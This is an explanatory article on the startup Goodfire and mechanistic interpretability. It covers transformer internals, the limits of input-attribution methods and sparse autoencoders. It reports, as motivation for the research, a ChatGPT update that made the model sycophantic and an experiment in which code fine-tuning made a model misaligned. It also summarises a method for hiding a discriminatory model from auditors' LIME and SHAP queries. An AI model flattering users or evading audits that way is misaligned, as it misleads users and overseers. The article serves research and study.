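# Goodfire and commercial mechanistic interpretability: why a startup would try to open the black box of AI models

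## What the black box is, and what interpretability companies want from opening it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) describes the aim as understanding the computational mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities. Researchers form an explanation of what a part does, then test it by altering the part or switching it off and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The field developed inside a few AI developers and universities. Since 2024 it has also been a business, and the best-known company in it is Goodfire, a San Francisco firm valued at $1.25 billion.

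A neural network is a large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a program runs the network on example data, measures the error in its output, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process many times. Nobody decides what any particular weight is for. People call the result a black box, although anyone with the file can see all of its weights. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, writes in his 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* that researchers have complete access to a model's weights and to every intermediate number it computes, so whatever is happening is "right there in the computational graph". They lack a description of the computation that a person could follow.

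An influential 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues likened interpreting a neural network to working back from a compiled program's machine instructions to readable source code (quoted at length by the blogger testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). The comparison is good but a little optimistic. A programmer wrote the compiled program's source code, with variable names and perhaps comments, whereas a trained network never had source code and there is no guarantee that a readable version exists.

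Publishing a model's weights does not explain how the model works. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models, and they are as opaque to Meta as to everyone else. Some developers keep their weights private, which adds secrecy to the problem for outsiders. For example, testingthewaters regrets that nobody outside the large laboratories can tell whether Goodfire's recent methods would work on those laboratories' unpublished designs.

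### One token through one layer

One of those models, Llama 3.3 70B, is a convenient example because Goodfire used its internal numbers to build an early product, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Llama is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. As an example, we can follow the last token, "of", through the model when the text so far is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

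The model first looks up "of" in a table and gets a list of 8,192 numbers. This list starts the token's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each transformer layer reads from and adds to. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, one after another, and each has two parts.

The first part, attention, moves information between tokens using 64 units called heads. Each head computes a short list of numbers from "of" (a query) and another from every token up to that point (a key). The closer the match between query and key, the more that token contributes. The head then computes a further list from each of those tokens, mixes these lists in those proportions, and adds the result to the residual stream at "of". This can add information about towers to the list at "of", which had none before.

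The second part, the feed-forward network or MLP, works on one token at a time. In each layer of this model it has 28,672 hidden units, and these are what people mean by a transformer's neurons. A neuron multiplies each of the 8,192 numbers by a weight of its own, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function that squashes negative values towards zero. The outcome is a single number. The neuron then adds a second fixed list of 8,192 weights to the residual stream, scaled by that number. Leaving out some rescaling, and a refinement by which Llama's neurons multiply two such sums together, the step is

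x_new = x + Σᵢ f(rᵢ · x) wᵢ

where x is the token's list after attention, rᵢ holds the weights with which neuron i reads the list, wᵢ holds the weights with which it writes to it, and f is the squashing function. So a neuron is a very small thing, and nothing like a piece of program. (The news site behind SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) told its readers that neurons are "code snippets", which is wrong.)

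After the eightieth layer, the model converts the final list into a score for each of roughly 128,000 possible next tokens. If it predicts correctly, "Paris" gets the highest score.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes along the way, such as f(rᵢ · x) or the residual stream itself. The network computes new activations for every token, while its weights stay the same whatever the text. Producing one token takes about 140 billion arithmetic operations, roughly two for each weight, and a researcher can record all of the results. The record might show that one neuron in layer 31 had an activation of 3.7. Nobody can tell from that alone what the activation was for, or whether the model would have produced "Paris" without it.

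To get further, researchers look for larger units. A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that they take to stand for one concept, a direction being a particular set of proportions among the 8,192 numbers. A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that carry out an identifiable step of computation. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho traces these terms to a group at OpenAI around Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata. He repeats their standard example from image networks, in which detectors for car windows, bodies and wheels feed into a detector for cars. A circuit for the Eiffel Tower sentence might consist of a few attention heads that carry the landmark's identity to the last token, plus some later neurons that turn "Eiffel Tower" and "city" into "Paris". Researchers can test this guess by ablation, which means switching those parts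 off to see whether "Paris" disappears while the model still completes other sentences correctly.

Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A list of 8,192 numbers can hold only 8,192 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more at nearly right angles. Concepts stored along these nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few are present at once. Ho told Sequoia that the field had "mostly" resolved the problem with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. Not everyone would agree, and Goodfire's own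 researchers have since argued that neurons were more readable than the field had assumed.

### Why testing from outside might not be enough

Developers can already check a model without looking inside it, by running it on test questions and watching what it does. Ho argues against relying on such tests, using two main examples in which a deliberate change to a model had unintended effects. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and urge them towards impulsive acts. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had sensed before release that the model felt "off", but, according to Ho, they had no tool for diagnosing the problem. In the other example, an experiment by Owain Evans's research group, a model was trained further on computer code with security holes in it. The model went on to praise Hitler and talk of enslaving humanity in conversations that had nothing to do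 with code.

Ho compares outside testing to running a clinical trial on a drug without studying its biochemistry. Roelof Botha, one of the Sequoia interviewers, objected that people used medicines and engines profitably long before anyone understood them. Ho largely agreed, noting that the steam engine started the Industrial Revolution before thermodynamics existed, but added that boilers also blew up. Botha's objection applies to AI too, since today's most capable models are products of black-box methods. A narrower version of Ho's argument still seems right. Tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and missing one does more harm as people give models more consequential work.

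It is unclear whether looking inside can fill the gap. Ho is confident mainly because interpretability researchers can read every activation and repeat any experiment as often as their computing budget allows, whereas neuroscientists struggle to record from a single cell. This access removes one of the obstacles that biology faces, but researchers still have to know what to look for in billions of numbers. Ho's other reason is that hardly anyone has tried. Ho guessed in the 2025 essay that fewer than 150 people in the world were then working on interpretability full time.

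### Goodfire

Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research. Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruiting startup that Ho had co-founded and where Balsam was the founding engineer. They left in 2023 because they were convinced that reducing the risks of AI was the most pressing problem to work on. In December 2023, Ho argued on the forum LessWrong that for-profit organisations could scale up safety work faster than nonprofits. McGrath had helped found the interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which he left in March 2024.

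Sources disagree about whether Balsam or McGrath is chief technology officer. The company's first funding announcement, *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), gives Balsam that title and names McGrath as chief scientist. Goodfire's February 2026 post, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, still lists McGrath as chief scientist, and Exa's directory page, *Goodfire Executives*, lists Balsam as chief technology officer. Only Salesforce Ventures, one of the investors, calls McGrath "CTO", which looks like a mistake.

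Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, which in the United States is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' financial interest. Its owners can still sell it. In 2024 Deng gave the purpose as "advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems". Goodfire has since changed the wording. In an earlier version of its website's *About Us* page, it wrote of understanding and thoughtfully designing superintelligent AI. On the current page, it describes its mission as building "the next generation of safe and powerful AI", with understanding as the means. A firm that aims to understand AI could make quite different choices about what to publish and whom to serve than one that aims to build better AI, and Goodfire's legal form does not determine which kind of firm it will be.

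Investors have put in a little over $200 million across three rounds.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons |
| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

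The April 2025 round, also announced by Goodfire's legal adviser Pillsbury (2025), notably included Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the investment by calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. The February 2026 round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, has since explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

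Goodfire is one of many organizations researching interpretability. Anthropic has an interpretability group, which Anthropic co-founder Olah built up. Google DeepMind has one too, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced its shift from ambitious reverse engineering towards more immediately practical problems. Contrary Research lists Tilde, Reticular and Wisent among the rival startups. Nonprofits such as Transluce and Timaeus work on related questions, as do groups at universities including Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv.

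### Understanding, learning, designing

Goodfire says it uses interpretability to "understand, learn from, and design AI systems". These three aims have different customers, and showing that the company has met each one would take different evidence.

Understanding a model means being able to explain why it produced an output and to trace a fault to its origin. The likely buyers are developers whose models behave in unwanted ways and firms that are accountable for a model's decisions; Ho mentions medical diagnosis and finance. Contrary Research names the Japanese internet company Rakuten and two AI testing organisations, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, as early partners. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Goodfire among four outside groups that began assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards in November 2026. Ho takes the standard of success from software engineering,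 where a programmer can trace a crash to the faulty line and compare two versions of a program to see exactly what changed. An equivalent for neural networks would have shown OpenAI what its April update had changed, even if nobody knew to look for flattery.

Ho also told Sequoia that researchers can measure what percentage of a network they can reconstruct from the features they have found, and increase that percentage. This is a weaker standard, since a reconstruction could be accurate overall without explaining a customer's particular failure. Ho's forecasts vary with the setting. Sonya Huang, the other Sequoia interviewer, introduced Ho as predicting that researchers will "fully decode" neural networks by 2028. But according to the essay, nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can be explained even in principle.

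Learning from models applies mostly to scientific ones. If a network trained on DNA or blood tests can predict things that specialists cannot, it has presumably found a pattern they missed, and the hope is to extract that pattern and teach it to people. Goodfire's precedent is a paper in which McGrath and colleagues extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. The buyers are biotechnology firms, hospitals and research institutes. SiliconANGLE names Prima Mente, a startup with a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease, as one of Goodfire's first customers, and Goodfire also lists the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners. Job advertisements collected on Startups Gallery's *Goodfire* in June 2026 included one for a salesperson in life sciences and another for language and robotics, which suggests where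 the company expected to make money.

Success is easier to recognise in science than in language, because findings can be checked against evidence from the natural world. Goodfire found that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model. Biologists already knew the tree, so this result checked the method but taught them nothing new about evolution. Goodfire also reported that the predictions of Prima Mente's model depended mainly on the length of DNA fragments in the blood, a signal absent from the existing literature on diagnosis. The company calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a large general-purpose model of this kind. But the pattern could be a quirk of the model's training data, so the claim depends on whether the signal holds up in other patients.

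Designing models is the most ambitious of the aims and probably the most lucrative. Goodfire calls this intentional design, which means using knowledge of a model's internals to guide its training. The customers are companies that train or adapt their own models. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire offers them Silico, a platform for finding and fixing faults. The company reports that a training method of this kind halved a language model's hallucinations, or confident false statements. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's openly published training materials to trace a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and had then tested targeted fixes.

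A design method would succeed if it changed one behaviour and left the rest alone, which the training in the insecure-code experiment failed to do. It would compete with ordinary retraining, which developers already know how to do, and a buyer will want to see the two compared at equal cost. An engineer can sometimes find a direction in the activations associated with a behaviour and push the activations along it to get the desired change, with very little idea of how the model produces that behaviour. A design method could therefore sell well without revealing much about how models work, which complicates the company's account of itself.

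## Why explaining an output is not the same as knowing the mechanism

Tools for explaining a model's decisions were widely used years before Goodfire existed, and most of them do not examine the model's internal workings. They give a post hoc explanation, an account of an output made after the fact, usually by scoring how much each input mattered. A bank might learn that an applicant's income counted in favour of a loan and existing debts counted against it. Producing such scores costs far less than analysing a network's internal workings, and if they were enough, few customers would have a reason to pay for that analysis.

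In papers on these methods, "features" are inputs, such as income or the brightness of a pixel, rather than patterns in a network's activations.

### How the standard methods score inputs

LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one, called a surrogate, in the neighbourhood of a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tried it on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". To explain the verdict on one post, the program makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, in which every word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Copies that are closer to the original post count for more. The surrogate g is the one that minimises

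Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the copies z, f(z) is the classifier's output, and π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²) gets smaller as the distance D(z) from the original grows. A cap on the number of words, often ten or fewer, keeps the result readable. The surrogate's weights for those words are the explanation. For images, the program greys out patches instead of deleting words.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players, and the winnings are the gap between this output and the model's average output. Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time and noting how much the expected output moves at each step. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

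φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of input orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive scoring that meets three conditions: the scores add up to the gap, an absent input gets zero, and an input's score does not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The method's weakness is v(S), because most models cannot run with inputs missing and someone has to choose what replaces them.

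Gradient saliency maps are used mostly for image networks. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the network's score for "bird", for example, would change if that pixel got slightly brighter. A computer can get the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass through the network, much as it does for the weights during training, and display them as a heat map. There are many variants. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Grad-CAM takes gradients at the last convolutional layer, where the network has already combined pixels into larger patterns. All of these methods need access to the weights, whereas LIME and the general version of SHAP only need to run the model.

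### One function with two sets of scores

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two always match in the data. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. At the input (1,1) the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the inputs.

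The conditional and interventional versions of the Shapley value give different expected outputs when we know only that x₂ is 1. The conditional version uses only the cases in the data where x₂ is 1. In those cases x₁ is also 1, so the expected output is 1. The interventional version sets x₂ to 1 and draws x₁ from the whole dataset, where it is 1 half the time, so the expected output is 0.5.

| Inputs known at (1,1) | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
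|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs there are only two orders, so each step gets a weight of one half. The conditional values are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25
φ₂ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

and the interventional values are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5
φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by conditional expectations, but to make the calculation practical they often assume that the inputs are independent, which gives the interventional answer instead. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is better than the conditional one, because an input the model doesn't use should get zero. But to get 0.5 for "x₂ only", the program has to run the model on (0,1), a combination that never occurs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance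 measures* (2020) finds serious flaws in both versions. The conditional one requires a second model of how the inputs relate to each other, and the interventional one depends on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

The interventional scores show that x₁ matters and x₂ does not, but they describe only the function, meaning which output goes with which input. Suppose one network copies x₁ straight to its output. A second has a hidden unit A that computes x₁ + x₂ and a hidden unit B that computes x₂, and its output is A − B. Both networks return x₁ for every input, so they get identical interventional scores and identical gradients (1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂), although the second uses x₂ twice and cancels it out. If further training halved the effect of B, the second network's output at (1,1) would rise from 1 to 1.5, a change no one could have foreseen from the scores.

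We can learn even less about the computation from conditional scores because they depend only on the cases that occur in the data. A model that returned x₂ and ignored x₁ would also get scores of 0.25 and 0.25.

### What happened when researchers tested the methods

A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using Inception v3, a photograph classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomized the weights starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new map with the original. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, alone or in a popular combination with Grad-CAM, gave practically the same map even when the whole network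 was random.

In a further experiment, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise which label went with which picture. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training pictures and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Some methods passed or failed depending on how the maps were compared. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's layers block by block, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks, but its correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once when they took the signs of the values into account. They also found that an edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. So a map can look convincing because it traces the object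 in the photograph, regardless of how the network used that object.

The experiment gave less decisive evidence about which methods to abandon. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained a digit and a shape, but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation picked out the right object and passed a modified test. Plain gradients also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer them over guided backpropagation.

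A dishonest developer could exploit a different weakness in LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, which are often easy to tell apart from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagined a firm that wants to use a discriminatory model but must let a regulator query it. They built classifiers that decided purely on race or gender, using data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They then trained a second classifier to recognise artificial inputs and sent these to a harmless model that used an irrelevant input as a decoy, while real cases went to the discriminatory model.

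The decoy replaced race as LIME's most important input for every held-out case in the two American datasets, and replaced gender in 91% of the German cases. For one defendant, LIME's weight on race went from −0.42 to zero, while its weight on the decoy went from zero to 0.42. The attack was somewhat less successful against SHAP, working for 84% of the defendants, 100% of the communities and 85% of the loans. The classifiers designed to fool SHAP also matched the original discriminatory model's decisions on only 75% to 91% of held-out cases. With two decoys, Slack and colleagues removed race from first place in SHAP's ranking only about 70% of the time.

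This was a deliberate fraud, and most models will not contain one. An auditor who could study the model's internals might find the part that detects artificial inputs, but the experiment did not test that.

Explanations can also mislead when a model isn't designed to deceive. People often want to know what would happen if an input changed, for instance whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that many methods for scoring inputs cannot answer such questions reliably. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate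 functions of each input, each input's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

If a model has a single input, such as income, completeness forces that input's score to equal the output minus the average output. Knowing that an applicant's result is 0.2 above average does not tell us whether it would rise or fall with slightly more income, because the model could slope either way at that point and have the same average.

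The general proof uses the same freedom. Take any behaviour near the applicant, rising or falling, and any score you like. As long as the class of models is flexible enough, which even moderately sized neural networks are, it contains a model with that behaviour and that score, because one can bend the function far away from the applicant until the average comes out right. It follows that a user who sees only the score cannot do better than guessing across all such models. In the paper's terms,

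specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two quantities are the worst-case chances of correctly recognising each of the two behaviours. A coin flip achieves equality.

A worst case need not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset, took twenty test examples for each, and used the scores to infer whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. They checked these inferences by changing the input slightly and running the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing. Gradients and LIME did better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test was perhaps harsh, since the researchers asked about the effect of single pixels, which hardly anyone needs to know.

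They recommended asking a precise question and answering it by running the model many times. Gradients are also provably reliable for this purpose when the change is small enough.

Later work has concentrated on correlated inputs, like x₁ and x₂ in the example. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring inputs one by one can fail for very simple functions with even one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead. This would remove the disagreement in the example, since both versions of the Shapley value give the pair 0.5, but it would not show how the network uses the pair.

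In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved, and checked by computer, that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every input. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. A lender might retrain a model on the same data with a different random seed and find that debt had replaced income as the main reason for refusals. Each ranking may have been right about its own model. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging over 25 or more models and reporting ties. This gives a stable answer, but it describes a family of models, and the applicant was turned down by only one of them.

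Explanations also depend on the method used to produce them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite an experiment with six methods and four tasks in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every such method relies on assumptions, and that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct until those assumptions are specified. Their ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions would make explanations easier to compare, but it would not make them more faithful to the model's computation.

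### When scores are good enough

Post hoc methods are still useful despite these results. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could use LIME to explain a prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, and one from Google's Inception network in about ten minutes, without access to either model's internals. A hospital or regulator that can only send queries to a private model cannot do mechanistic interpretability on it, but can run LIME.

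The scores can also expose serious faults. The newsgroup classifier was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on ordinary websites about religion. Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people with no training in machine learning to delete words that looked irrelevant. After three rounds, which took under eleven minutes in total on average, the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites.

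In another experiment they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies by choosing wolf photographs that all had snow in them. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. But the explanations pointed to the actual fault, and students could recognize it without knowing which neurons detected snow.

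For simple models, SHAP values may come close to a full description. If a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and the inputs are independent, an input's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average. Anyone who knows the averages can recover the calculation. Many audits also only need to establish whether an output depends on something it should not. Auditors can test that well enough with repeated queries, provided the firm is not trying to cheat.

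In a 2019 paper, as Slack and colleagues summarise it, Cynthia Rudin argued that post hoc explanations need not be faithful to the model and that they present correlations instead of information about the original computation. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin advises replacing black boxes with models that people can interpret, such as short decision trees or models that add up a separate curve for each input. The case is strong when a decision depends on a few columns of a table, as it often does in lending or bail. If a simple model predicts about as well as a black box, people can read the model itself and don't need an approximate explanation.

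The argument also applies to mechanistic interpretability, which mostly studies networks that other people have already trained for performance alone. The 2025 survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that this may not be the best strategy. It describes attempts to train networks whose parts are easier to read, but reports that many of them performed worse than ordinary networks and that superposition tended to return. Nobody has a decision tree that can write software or hold a conversation. Rudin's alternative is therefore mostly unavailable to someone who wants to understand a large language model, which leaves scoring the model's inputs or studying the network as it is.

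### What a mechanistic claim has to add

Input scores are meant to explain why a model made a particular decision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes this from explaining how a model solves a whole class of problems, which is the aim of mechanistic work. The survey, whose dozens of authors include Goodfire's Tom McGrath, defines understanding by what people can do with it. Knowledge of the mechanism should let them predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve a practical goal such as controlling the network better.

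A mechanistic explanation therefore has to name internal parts and say what each one does. For the second network in the earlier example, the explanation would be that A adds the inputs, B carries x₂, and the output is their difference. A list of concepts present in the activations would not be enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that features describe activations in isolation, while a circuit also shows how the parts act on one another. Mechanistic explanations can also take other forms. In the 1990s, researchers described small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, as machines that move between a limited number of states.

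Input scores can leave out how a model computes its answer. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The model learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which turn numbers into waves, rather than adding digits and carrying as a person might. The researchers worked this out only after training it. Scores for the inputs would have shown only that both numbers affect the answer, which was already known. Goodfire cites a similar finding in large language models, which appear to arrange numbers along a helix and add them by rotation.

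The explanation also needs a causal test, and the simplest is ablation. If B subtracts x₂, then setting B to zero at (1,1) should raise the output from 1 to 2, and it does. But large networks rarely run with a part set to zero, and they may respond in strange ways that are poor evidence of how they normally work. SHAP has the same problem with unrealistic inputs.

Activation patching avoids some of this by using values the network itself produced. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and records the activations for the Italy prompt. The researcher then reruns the France prompt, replacing the activations of one part, perhaps a single attention head, with those from the Italy run. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that part carries information that distinguishes the two countries.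 If the answer stays the same, it probably does not, although a backup elsewhere in the network could be masking its role. Repeating this for every part shows where in the network the difference matters. A finer version, path patching, changes only what one part passes to one other part.

The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Both of these prompts ask for a city, so swapping activations between them will not reveal the parts that make the model answer with a city. Patching is also slow, since each test normally takes another run of the model. Researchers often estimate the results with gradients instead, using much the same mathematics as a saliency map but applied to the model's internal parts. Mechanistic researchers therefore also use attribution to suggest which parts matter, but they still have to explain what those parts do.

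Finally, the explanation should make correct predictions about inputs that weren't used to find it. The account of A and B predicts an output of 1 at (1,0) and 0 at (0,1), two inputs that never occur in the data. With real networks, the hardest predictions are about failures. The survey mentions researchers who used their account of a game-playing network to explain when it would fail to get the highest reward. It also mentions others who replaced the curve detectors in an image network with simple handmade parts. Replacing parts is a much more demanding check than asking whether a description sounds right. If the replacement works, the researchers have probably understood something about the original.

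### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Mechanistic research often falls short of this standard. According to the survey, which was written by researchers in the field, their colleagues have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and some interpretations that seemed convincing later turned out to be false. In one case, people tried to name what certain directions in BERT, an early language model, stood for by looking at the texts that activated them most strongly. They came up with very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. People can find plausible meanings even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

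Even when an explanation passes causal tests, other explanations may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and then ruling out the case where both are, or by checking separately for "only x₁" and "only x₂" and combining the results. These different algorithms give the same outputs, so the question is whether the usual tests can identify which one the network uses.

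They started with the network's parts, testing every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could be carrying out the intermediate steps. They tested each candidate causally by replacing activations with those from other inputs, as in activation patching, and checking whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different placements, so the test could not show which algorithm the network was using or which neurons carried it out.

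When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started from algorithms. No network had a unique circuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. The networks were tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves little evidence to separate one explanation from another. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope that a model trained on many tasks may have fewer competing explanations. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits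 in its last few layers alone. They could not search the rest of that network. They say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models still has to show why.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that in larger models, the circuit researchers find can change a great deal when they reword the prompts or swap a few examples for equivalent ones. This resembles the unstable rankings that Caraker and colleagues found, except that here the network stays the same, so at least some of the reported structure must come from the choice of examples.

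Whether this difference matters depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and this doesn't trouble them. A developer who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour may likewise be content with any circuit that allows a reliable fix. But if a patient or a court wants to know the actual reason for a decision, and several incompatible accounts fit equally well, presenting one of them as the reason would be misleading, however many ablations support it.

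Stricter tests could rule out some competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states, including the parts it leaves out, and that researchers should check it against several criteria instead of one. The survey recommends a more commercial test, which is to compare interpretability tools fairly with other methods on real tasks that researchers haven't chosen to favor their own. Few such comparisons existed by 2025, and interpretability tools were not consistently useful in them.

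All of these tests also require a sensible way to divide the network into parts. Méloux and colleagues could treat each neuron as a part because there were so few. In a language model, many neurons and attention heads appear to be polysemantic, and the most popular remedy, the sparse autoencoder, loses some of the information it is supposed to explain.

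## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

Goodfire built its first tools on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which extract features from a model's activations. Researchers hope these features will be easier to name than neurons. The method rests on the superposition hypothesis. A toy case shows how a network could store overlapping concepts and still read them.

### Three concepts in two numbers

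Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record three concepts. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, drawn as three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each of the two activations by the corresponding number in the concept's arrow and adding the products. The result is 1 when the activations equal that arrow and −0.5 when they equal either of the other two. A ReLU then turns negative results into zero.

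| Concepts present | Readings for f₁, f₂, f₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

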